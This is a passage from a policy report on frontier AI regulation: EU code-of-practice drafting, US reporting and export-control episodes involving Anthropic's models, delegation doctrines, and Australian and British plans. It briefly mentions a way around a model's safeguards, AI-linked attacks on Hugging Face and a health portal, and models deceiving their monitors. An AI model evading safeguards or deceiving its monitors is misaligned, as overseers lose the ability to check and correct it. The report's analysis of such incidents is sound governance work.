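The complaints continued until the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, objected that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the last weeks. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaign groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging conflicts of interest at the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. A regulator that lacks staff of its own needs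 outside help, and the firms that know the industry often have clients in it.

EU officials deny that industry pressure weakened the code, according to Dawn. The clearest change to check is the one that made assessing several risks to fundamental rights voluntary, which alarmed the seven members of the European Parliament. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, the experts left fundamental rights off the final code's list of risks that every signatory must assess. But each signatory must also use a broad set of factors to draw up its own list of possible systemic risks, which could include a risk to fundamental rights.

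The experts argued for the change on the grounds that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer never hears about, so the companies that build products on it should answer for violations of rights. An employer that uses a model to reject older applicants, for example, knows more about that use than the developer does. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits the developers. The drafts alone do not show whether the experts found it persuasive or gave in to pressure.

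Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told IAPP that the companies had "obtained important concessions", while his side had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. No elected body voted on what sounds like an ordinary political bargain.

A newer dispute is whether the code relaxes the Act itself. The Act requires developers to keep current information on the energy they use to develop a model. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026), a member of the European Parliament complained that the code contains exemptions from this requirement, and the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026. If the complaint is right, the experts excused companies from something the legislature required. The Ombudswoman can criticise the Commission but can't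 remove an exemption.

Companies also win concessions from legislatures, as when California changed SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. Legislators may even be easier to influence in one respect, since they need campaign donations and officials do not.

The public record differs. A committee of the California Assembly listed those changes before the final votes, and each member's vote is public. In Europe the experts published their successive drafts, but the public learned of Meta's paper because campaigners obtained it. Companies can also lobby a regulator every year, long after newspapers have stopped covering the issue. The evidence does not show that industry influences statutes less than codes, but it does support requiring those who draft codes to publish details of their meetings, the submissions they receive and their reasons for each major change.

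### The reporting rules of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from AI developers within 90 days. Under section 4.2 of the text in the Federal Register (2023), companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government about:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
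- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of their red-teaming.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP applied only until the department set its own conditions. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about the nation's capacity to defend itself, to require developers to report to the Commerce Department. The Mercatus Center, a research centre where Dean Ball was a fellow, criticised this use of the law. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to make the reporting regular, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

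Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His later letter to Congress, in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), confirms the date. The order had lasted less than 15 months. Trump did not have to show that the reports were useless or too expensive in order to revoke it.

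A finished regulation would have been harder to remove, and a statute harder still. In most fields, a US agency that repeals a regulation must first publish its proposal, take comments and give reasons that can survive a challenge in court. If the aim is for a reporting duty to outlast the president who introduced it, this case is good evidence for putting the duty in statute.

### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

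The Commerce Department's action of June 2026, which lasted 18 days, is the closest the US has come to using a power to halt a frontier model.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which rules out any requirement for a licence or clearance before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards |
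| 12 June | Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requires a licence before any foreign national can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5; Anthropic turns both off for everyone |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the restrictions |

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone. Officials had apparently learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from finding flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models,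 according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters are routine for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

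Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter cited as its legal basis. Both are doubtful grounds for what Lutnick did.

The first is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It authorises interim controls on technology that the government has identified as essential to national security, through a process that must involve several agencies and a public comment period (FindLaw). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). It is unclear whether the government had ever identified Anthropic's models in the way the section requires.

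The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It deals with military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign national, including Canadians.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable's users send prompts and receive answers, but never see the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the bureau decided in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. Mondaq adds that the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it has none. The government's best reply is probably that a foreign rival could use remote access to copy a model's abilities through distillation.

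No court ruled on any of this because the customer, Legion LegalTech, dropped its suit when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit would have been hard to win anyway. U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) contains a section that exempts export controls from the usual federal rules on public consultation and judicial review. Legion could still have argued that Lutnick had exceeded the statute, but it could not have used the ordinary route for challenging an agency. In 1991 ACUS, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, recommended repealing the same exemption in an earlier export law, but Congress included it again in 2018.

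Lutnick withdrew the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A frontier AI act would impose much the same duties, but these apply to only one developer, and Congress never voted on them.

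The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, GPT-5.6, that month. OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Groups that disagree about how much regulation AI needs objected to these methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants mandatory government standards, wrote in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the two actions created a "de facto" licensing scheme. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter was the preclearance that Trump's order had ruled out ten days earlier, and that it involved less process than the voluntary scheme.

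Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary scheme. A company that hears this will probably not see the scheme as voluntary.

Some also suspected that the June letter was revenge. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kessler said the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks. That may well be true, but Lutnick published no criteria, so outsiders could not check whether he would have treated another company the same way.

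### Statute, an independent agency, or both

The June restrictions are weaker evidence for putting the detail in statute than they appear, because Lutnick was using a statute. Congress had given his department a broad power over exports, with few of the usual checks, and he applied it to something Congress had probably not had in mind. Biden had done something similar with the Defense Production Act. In both cases there was no frontier AI act, and officials used older powers to regulate developers.

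Both cases therefore support an act written for frontier AI, but an act that only granted power would repeat the problem. It would have to define which dangers justify a restriction, who decides, what they must publish and how a company can appeal. Anthropic asked for a "statutory process" of this kind in the statement announcing the shutdown. ARI, which trusts developers much less, also wants a clearly defined procedure for pausing a model.

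An independent agency would deal with a different part of the problem, because its head could refuse to punish a company that the president disliked, or to spare one that he favoured, without being dismissed for it. The Supreme Court has just made such an agency much harder to create. On 29 June 2026, the day before Lutnick withdrew the restrictions, it voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) to strike down the rule that a president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court overruled a 1935 precedent that had upheld such protections.

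The Federal Reserve kept its independence, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains. An AI regulator would look more like the Federal Trade Commission than a central bank, so Congress could not count on shielding its leaders from dismissal. In the US, protection against political misuse will have to come mostly from the text of the statute and the judges who enforce it.

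Britain has more freedom to make a regulator independent, since Parliament can create one and limit the grounds on which ministers may remove its board. The EU's AI Office lacks this independence because it is part of the Commission, whose members are politicians.

Shielding a regulator from ministerial pressure also puts it beyond voters' control, and companies will still lobby it. Where the constitution allows, it is probably better to put the main duties and the limits on any power to halt a model in statute, and leave the technical detail to an independent regulator.

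### What courts let legislatures delegate

In the United States, the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing its legislative power to an agency. In practice, Congress may delegate a great deal as long as it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test the Supreme Court set in 1928. The court has not struck down a federal statute under the doctrine since the 1930s.

The Supreme Court did not change that in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), though many lawyers had expected it to. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, and Congress had let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decide how much they pay. The court upheld the scheme by six to three. The majority thought the statute gave the FCC enough guidance because it specified whom the fund should help and limited the contributions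 to what was "sufficient" for that purpose. An AI act that told a regulator to require testing "sufficient" to detect specified dangers would have a similar defence.

The case matters for private verifiers too. The challengers also objected to a private company calculating how much money the FCC's fund needs. The court accepted the arrangement because the company only advises and the FCC decides. On that reasoning, Congress can safely let a verifier report that a model is too dangerous, as long as the government decides whether to act. A law that made the verifier's verdict binding would be more vulnerable to challenge.

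The major questions doctrine limits how agencies use their powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency claimed that an old and little-used provision let it move electricity generation away from coal. The Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance. A challenger could make the same argument against an export rule that switched off a product used by hundreds of millions of people, although judges tend to defer more to the government on national security.

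For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended that practice and required judges to work out the best reading themselves. The case arose because a federal agency had made herring boats pay for the observers it put on board, though the statute did not clearly specify who should pay. If an AI act required outside evaluators without specifying who pays them, a rule that made developers pay would invite the same kind of lawsuit. A sentence in the act specifying who pays would prevent this.

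Congress can still delegate openly after *Loper Bright*. The court accepted that a statute can leave an agency to define a term, or give it latitude with a word such as "appropriate". Judges then check that the agency has stayed within the limits of that delegation and given proper reasons.

The EU's treaties set stricter formal limits. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the essential elements of a subject to stay in the statute, and the statute must define the aims, content, scope and duration of any power to adopt delegated acts. The legislature can also reserve a right to revoke the power.

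The Court of Justice treats political choices as essential. In 2012 it annulled EU rules on sea patrols because they gave border guards powers over people on boats, which involved political choices and affected fundamental rights. By that standard, the Commission can probably adjust the AI Act's compute threshold but could not use a delegated act to decide how great a risk of catastrophe the public should accept. (The AI Act avoids the difficulty by leaving that decision out.)

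Courts in the United Kingdom cannot strike down an act of Parliament, and no rule reserves essential matters for statute, so Parliament may delegate as much as it likes. This is why the Lords committees object to skeleton bills before they pass. The courts can, however, quash regulations that exceed the powers granted by the parent act.

One word in an act can limit the regulations a minister makes under it. An act allowed the home secretary to clarify the meaning of "serious disruption" by protesters, and in 2023 regulations defined it as anything "more than minor". The High Court ruled that this exceeded the power, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2025, because "serious" cannot mean "more than minor". The new power to amend the Online Safety Act covers harm from illegal AI-generated content, and the same approach would apply to it. A minister who used it to make rules about addiction to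 lawful chatbots would probably lose in court.

### Wording a safer power

Suppose a legislature is choosing between two clauses. The first is short: "The regulator may make such rules about frontier AI as it considers appropriate." The second is longer:

> The regulator must set by rule the tests that a developer must complete, at its own expense, before releasing a frontier model. The tests must be sufficient to detect whether the model could materially help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The regulator may suspend a model if it finds, in writing and with reasons, that the model poses an imminent risk of such harm. A suspension ends after 45 days unless a court extends it.

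The short clause would fail in the EU because it defines no aim or scope. It might pass the nondelegation test in the US, but the first attempt to use it to halt a model would raise a major question, since Congress would not have mentioned halting models. It would be lawful in Britain, but it would give a court very little to hold the regulator to.

The longer clause makes the regulator's powers more secure and harder to misuse. Congress would have expressly authorised suspensions. A regulator that gave in to lobbying and accepted an afternoon of testing would have to explain how that was "sufficient". An official with a grudge against one company would have to write a finding that a judge could compare with the treatment of the company's competitors. The 45 days come from the FRONTIER Act, whereas Anthropic's draft would require a judge's order first.

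The same act could also require the regulator to publish draft rules, disclose its meetings with companies, and submit each rule to the legislature. It could state that the ordinary law of judicial review applies, which would have helped Legion in June.

But precise wording can leave out the next danger. After the attack on Hugging Face, the regulator in this example could have suspended OpenAI's models only if it found an imminent risk of something far worse. The legislature could add "or gain unauthorised access to another organisation's computer systems" to the list of harms. It could also let the regulator add harms of similar gravity, with each addition lapsing after a year unless the legislature approves it.

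## Which arrangement is clearer and simpler to comply with

A precise clause is more work to write than a vague one, but it saves work for everyone who has to apply it afterwards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, turned this into a way of choosing between rules and principles. (Kaplow's "standard" is a principle such as "drive at a reasonable speed", and has nothing to do with technical standards.)

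Whoever writes a rule must work out in advance what people should do. With a principle, much of that work happens later, when a company, a regulator or a judge decides what the principle requires in a particular case. Each of them has to repeat some of the research that the rule's drafter would have done once, so the case for a rule is stronger the more often people have to apply the law.

### When a detailed rule pays for itself

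Take some invented figures. A rule on testing AI models costs $10 million to write, and a principle costs $1 million. Each decision about what the law requires then costs $0.1 million under the rule and $0.6 million under the principle. After *n* decisions, the totals in millions are:

- rule: 10 + 0.1*n*
- principle: 1 + 0.6*n*

The principle and the rule each cost a total of $11.8 million over 18 decisions. The principle is cheaper if there are fewer decisions, and the rule is cheaper if there are more.

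Frontier AI has few developers, which seems to favour principles. If five companies each release two models a year, and each release requires one decision, the first year costs $11 million under the rule and $7 million under the principle. But the total cost under the principle reaches that of the rule in the second year, provided that nobody has to rewrite the rule. The table continues the example for three years and 30 decisions.

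| | Writing ($m) | Applying ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| Rule that needs no changes | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Rule rewritten each year at full cost | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| Rule revised in years two and three for $3 million each time | 16 | 3 | 19 |

The frequency and size of changes to a rule therefore matter a lot. People who worked on the EU's code of practice disagreed about how often to update it. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial website run by one of the drafters, reproduces a statement in which the drafters of the safety chapter suggested a review about every two years. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wanted quarterly updates, as his *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. If each update took as much work as writing the rule from scratch, a quarterly rule would need 20 decisions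 a quarter to be worth writing, but it would need far fewer if the updates were small corrections.

The number of decisions is also less certain than it looks. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the AI Act's compute threshold within a few years. One release can also require several decisions. Signatories to the code must each assess four named risks, so ten releases involve at least 40 judgements. If each judgement costs as much as a decision in the example, the rule is already cheaper in the first year, at $14 million against $25 million.

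These sums leave out the harm from mistakes. Suppose releasing a dangerous model does $10 billion of harm, and the rule lets one through in every 1,000 decisions because it tests for the wrong thing. Over ten decisions, the expected harm is $100 million. If developers who apply the principle carefully make half as many mistakes, the expected harm is $50 million, and that difference is far larger than the cost of writing and applying either one. But if developers read the principle in their own favour and let a dangerous model through in every 500 decisions, the expected harm is $200 million. Nobody knows the real error rates, so Kaplow's method can't settle the choice where one mistake could be catastrophic. It works better for routine duties such as filing reports.

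### Clear wording, ease of use and fit

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver offers three tests of a good rule. Its words should have well-defined meanings that its readers share (transparency). People should be able to apply it without too much effort (accessibility). It should produce the conduct its author wanted (congruence).

Diver's example is a law on when airline pilots must retire. A rule that says "at 60" is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds some safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. A rule that says "when they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident" fits the law's aim more closely, but people will disagree about what it means. Tables that combine factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight could be both clear and accurate, but they would be tedious to use.

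Rules on testing AI models run into the same problem:

| Wording | Clear? | Easy to apply? | Fits the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Test every model for 20 business days" | Yes | Yes | Poorly, since some models need more time and others less |
| "Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk" | No | Less than it seems, because the developer must investigate the risk first | Yes, if developers and the legislature mean the same thing by "unreasonable" |
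| A table of testing periods by type of risk, test scores, tools and safeguards | Yes | No | Perhaps, until the models change |

No wording is best on all three tests, and Diver calls generalisations about the right degree of precision "inherently suspect". But some kinds of duty favour a particular kind of wording. When people can easily hide a breach, Diver expects clear rules, because they are easier to enforce. A developer can easily keep quiet about an incident, so this favours a fixed reporting deadline. Diver expects vaguer criteria for licences, which depend on a prediction about future conduct. A decision to release a model similarly depends on what the model and its users will do later. Diver also expects lawmakers to choose flexible or intricate formulas where a wrong classification has very serious consequences, which would count against a flat requirement of 20 days of testing.

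The legal level matters because more participants with different values take longer to agree on a precise text. Diver therefore expects legislatures to prefer vague texts, especially if fewer people will fill in the detail later. The AI Act fits this description. Parliament and the Council kept the duties for the most advanced models very short, and nine of the code's thirteen experts then wrote the chapter that explains them.

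In the invented example, if a regulator could write the rule for $4 million instead of $10 million, the rule would pay for itself after 6 decisions instead of 18. This saving is an advantage of delegation, but a legislature can get some of it by copying another state's text, as New York and Illinois did with California's.

Diver also suggests that a regulator measure a rule's clarity by giving a sample of readers hypothetical cases and asking what the rule requires. The rule is transparent if the readers agree with each other, and it fits its purpose if their answers match its author's. The faster they answer, the more accessible it is. Diver thought such experiments expensive and imperfect, but frontier AI has so few developers that a government could try a draft on all of their compliance teams in a week or two.

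### Why a short statute does not make a simple regime

Article 55 of the AI Act lists four duties, but a developer that signs the code's safety chapter takes on 10 commitments, divided into 32 measures, in a 40-page document with four appendices. The transparency and copyright chapters add another eight measures. California's SB 53 puts more of the working detail in the statute and has no accompanying code.

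| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Where most of the detail is | 40 measures in the code | SB 53, and each developer's framework on ten subjects |
| Deadline for the first incident report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Time for testing | At least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
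| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The developer | The developer |

The EU's regime is longer. The code also covers matters that a reader of the Act would not expect. For example, a signatory that has made a first report on an unresolved incident must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Length is a poor measure of how hard a rule is to comply with, though. SB 53 is simpler partly because it leaves some questions open that the code settles. A Californian developer knows how long it must test because it chose the period itself. This makes the duty about as clear to the company as a legal duty can be, but it gives the public no assurance that the period is long enough.

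Frontier developers also have to obey several of these laws at once. If someone steals a model's weights and this leads to an injury, a developer that follows the code has five days to make its first report in the EU. California allows 15 days and, from January, New York will allow 72 hours. Each deadline is clear, but they start from different moments, and the company needs a lawyer to keep track of them. Moving the deadlines from statutes to regulations would not help. Governments could instead adopt the same deadlines or accept each other's forms.

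Brundage estimated that a large company with mature safety work would need at most one more programme manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer to follow most of the code's second draft. The main worry in *Feedback on the Second Draft* was that companies might waste effort rewording information they already publish, which could give safety a bad name among their staff. The final code partly addresses this by letting companies refer to information they have already sent to the AI Office. Brundage also suggested a target of under 50 pages for the code, and the safety chapter alone is 40 pages long.

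Readers disagree about how clear the safety chapter is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) objects that it gives too little guidance on turning requirements such as measurable risk tiers into effective risk management. Both could be right, since the Act was so unclear that the chapter could improve on it and still give too little guidance.

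### The code's rules on who is responsible

Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for risk, looks like one of the easier parts of the code. It does not depend on unsettled science, and banks have had risk committees for a long time. Measure 8.1 even describes an arrangement that a company can copy:

- a committee of the board oversees the management of risk;
- the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates;
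- another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors them;
- someone such as a chief audit executive checks that the whole system works.

The code presumes that a company with this arrangement has fulfilled the measure, but only if the arrangement is "appropriate" for the risks of its models. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which is not much more specific.

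A developer's chief risk officer might have no role in research but receive a bonus that depends on the head of research. Measure 8.1 does not mention bonuses, but Measure 8.3, on risk culture, lists suitable incentives and enough independence for safety staff as signs of a healthy company. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this developer complies. The company cannot rely on a literal reading, because the code calls for every measure to be interpreted in light of its purpose.

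The European Commission's report on how to interpret Commitment 8 came out in October 2026, more than 15 months after the code. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, the longest of the three measures, because "the need for clarification is greatest here". Interpreting this passage of less than two pages takes a lot of legal work. The report considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose, and then general principles of EU law such as proportionality.

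By Kaplow's reasoning, the report may still be worth what it cost. If ten companies would each have paid lawyers for the same analysis, the Commission saved them most of that expense by doing it once. But the report covers only one of the ten commitments, and many of the companies had presumably set up their committees before it came out. Putting the same words in the AI Act would have left the same ambiguity and made it harder to correct.

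### What happened in nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fire rules show why it moved away from detailed requirements. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that damaged the cables of important safety equipment. The commission responded in 1980 with a detailed rule. One way to comply was to keep the cables of duplicate safety systems more than 20 feet apart, with nothing combustible between them and fire detectors and automatic fire suppression in the area.

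An inspector could check that distance with a tape measure. But many plants were older than the rule, and their owners asked for exemptions where they thought a different layout was just as safe. Since 2004 the commission has let owners comply instead by analysing how a fire could start and spread in their own plant and showing that the reactor could still shut down safely.

This kind of analysis depends on probabilistic risk assessment, which the commission decided in 1995 to use more widely. Engineers list the chains of failures that could damage a reactor's core and estimate how often each would happen. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the backup pumps fail in one of every 1,000 such breaks, that chain should occur about once in a million years. Adding up the estimates for all the chains shows which parts of the plant contribute most to the danger, and therefore where strict rules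 are worth their cost.

Regulators of frontier AI cannot copy this approach yet. The nuclear industry had decades of records from about a hundred reactors on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a model deceives its monitors, and a developer may replace the model before anyone could collect them. The commission also began with detailed rules and relaxed them as it learned more, so its history does not show that a regulator can safely begin with principles, the approach *From Principles to Rules* recommends for most AI safety practices.

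The more useful precedent is probably the choice the commission gave owners, who could keep to the 1980 rule for certainty or gain flexibility by doing the analysis and defending it.

### Box-ticking and vagueness

Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can encourage a "box-ticking attitude", while principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce. One provision of the EU's code encouraged box-ticking in its draft form, and the current version risks leaving companies uncertain and being costly to enforce.

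The second draft set a target for elicitation at the highest tiers of risk. Engineers were to spend, on average, 75% as many hours on it as on the company's largest non-safety project. Brundage pointed out that the largest project may employ hundreds of people, so a company would have to nearly double its engineering staff or drastically cut its other work. A company could also have met the target on paper by relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work, since the two overlap.

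The final code instead uses the terms "adequate staffing" and "adequate engineering budgets". That removes the absurd result, but a company with three overworked testers can now claim its staffing is adequate, and the AI Office would have to prove otherwise.

Combining a default figure with a general duty avoids the main problems of using either alone. The code's 20 business days of testing are such a default. A company must keep testing after 20 days if the tests are plainly unfinished, and one with a faster method can explain why it needed less time. The drawbacks are that a company can never be completely certain it has complied, and that somebody has to read the explanations.

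ACUS, which generally favours precise agency rules, once urged the US securities regulator to put its interpretations into rules "to the maximum feasible extent". That makes sense for an agency that handles many similar filings. The AI Office has less need to put its interpretations into rules because it deals with far fewer companies and can talk to each of them. However, private answers do not help a competitor with the same question.

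### Whether large developers can bear the uncertainty

*From Principles to Rules* assumes that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. This is easy to accept as far as staffing goes, because three extra employees are a trivial expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

The AI Act's fines are a bigger worry, because they rise with turnover and a company could misjudge what "adequate" means. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the code confers no presumption of conformity, so following it does not remove that risk. A cautious company might therefore delay a useful model for months. The Commission could reduce the problem without making the rules more specific, for example by answering companies' questions in public and fining only clear breaches in the first years.

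The assumption also weakens as more companies cross the threshold. The code lets small and medium-sized companies put less detail in their reports to the AI Office, but this does little to help a start-up that doesn't know whether its testing was sufficient.

Uncertainty about what the rules require can favor a large developer, which can pay lawyers to argue for years about whether its testing was adequate. A regulator with a small staff has to choose which disputes to pursue. The drafters of the code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Without staff on that scale, a regulator may achieve more with a few crude but enforceable rules than with a well-designed principle it lacks the people to enforce.

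## How Australia and Britain could divide the obligations

A frontier AI regulator in Australia or Britain would start with few staff and no codes of its own, so at first companies would have to rely mostly on the statute. Australia has promised both an act and a regulator. Since September, two parliamentary committees have asked the British government for both, but it has committed to neither.

### Australia's plan

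Australia intends to legislate its protections through "Australian AI Standards", which, despite their name, are not technical standards from a standards body. They began in July 2026 mainly as rules for large data centres, on matters such as power supply and water use, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. Australia added the frontier AI duties in November. Ministers have not made clear whether the Standards will be sections of the act or rules issued under it.

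The duty to "respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change" suggests that somebody other than Parliament will do at least some of the updating. Piper Alderman expects the Australian AI Safety Institute to provide expertise as global standards evolve, so the duty may end up covering international standards. If it does, the act needs to let regulations adopt later versions of those standards. Under Australia's Legislation Act 2003, regulations can normally refer to an outside document only as it existed when the regulations started, unless the parent act permits later versions. Without that permission, ministers would have to make a new regulation for every new edition of an ISO standard. A company could also "respond" to a new rule by explaining why it won't follow it, so the drafters should probably write "comply with" instead.

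Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's remark that it was not his goal to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk" is weak evidence that Australia will delegate the detailed obligations to regulations. He was worried about losing investment, and a government with that worry might delegate the detail or might simply impose fewer duties. He made the remark on 15 July, according to BowerGroupAsia's *Australian Prime Minister Albanese Seeks To Legislate AI Standards*, two months before OpenAI told his government about the intrusion into the health portal and four months before the frontier plan.

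As summarised in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) by the law firm Piper Alderman, the final report of the parliamentary committee on AI also does not divide companies' obligations between an act and lower rules. The report makes 46 recommendations, many of them about data centres, copyright and government purchasing. For frontier developers, the committee wants active monitoring of risks, clear deadlines for reporting incidents, and outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to a lab. Labs that train abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

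However, the committee's proposed "limited-use protections" plainly need an act, because an AI regulator's code couldn't bind other regulators. These protections would stop regulators from penalising a company based on information it had been required to hand over, though regulators could still investigate independently. The committee also wants a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, where members could examine new rules after the act has passed.

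Australian politics seem to favour a fairly full statute. The committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair both signed its early advice in October, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. Labor lacks a Senate majority, so it needs votes from other parties. Information Age reports that the government expects to publish more details by the end of 2026 and introduce the bill in 2027.

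### Britain's committees and ministers

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is clearer than the Australian plan about who should decide what. The committee wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to require independent verification and to stop a model. At present each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it, which the lawyers' society SCL identifies as a weakness in its summary of the report.

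If ministers set the limit by regulations instead of Parliament putting it in an act, MPs could accept or reject it but not amend it, which is what the Lords committees disliked about skeleton bills. The MPs insist that companies, the public and Parliament should know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. An act could meet that demand by requiring ministers to publish the institute's advice alongside each limit they set.

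The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. ITPro reports that this regulator would set codes of practice itself. But the committee was mostly worried about discrimination, privacy and people who cannot get redress, so its bill would cover far more companies. Britain could satisfy both committees with a framework act that has a separate part for frontier developers.

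The British government's position has shifted several times. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). The King's Speech that July repeated the idea more vaguely, and 20 months later Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026) found no bill or consultation. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said binding rules could follow if voluntary testing stopped working, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. By October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports.

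Then in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against forcing developers to accept independent testing. His reason, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, was that American and Chinese companies might respond by withholding their best models from Britain.

Reynolds has a point about bargaining power, since Britain is a much smaller market than the EU. But the leading developers have put up with binding duties in Europe and California, and Britain could reduce their extra work by accepting the documents they already write for the AI Office. His argument is also hard to reconcile with the clause his government proposed in October, which would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. And the argument applies equally to duties in regulations and duties in an act, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

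Prime Minister Andy Burnham would rather start with an international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" that he will seek through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, including prompt incident reports and independent checks on developers. Such an agreement would bind companies in Britain only after Parliament, or a minister with a suitable power, wrote it into domestic law, so the government has a reason to have a framework act ready.

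The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest thing to a frontier AI bill now before the British Parliament. It would make essential services, data centres and managed IT providers report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers are considering whether to add AI incidents, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that only the victims might have to report them. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would have had to report the attack on it, but OpenAI would not. According to Mondaq, Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, and the government is resisting another peer's proposal for a single cyber regulator.

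### Australia's online safety codes

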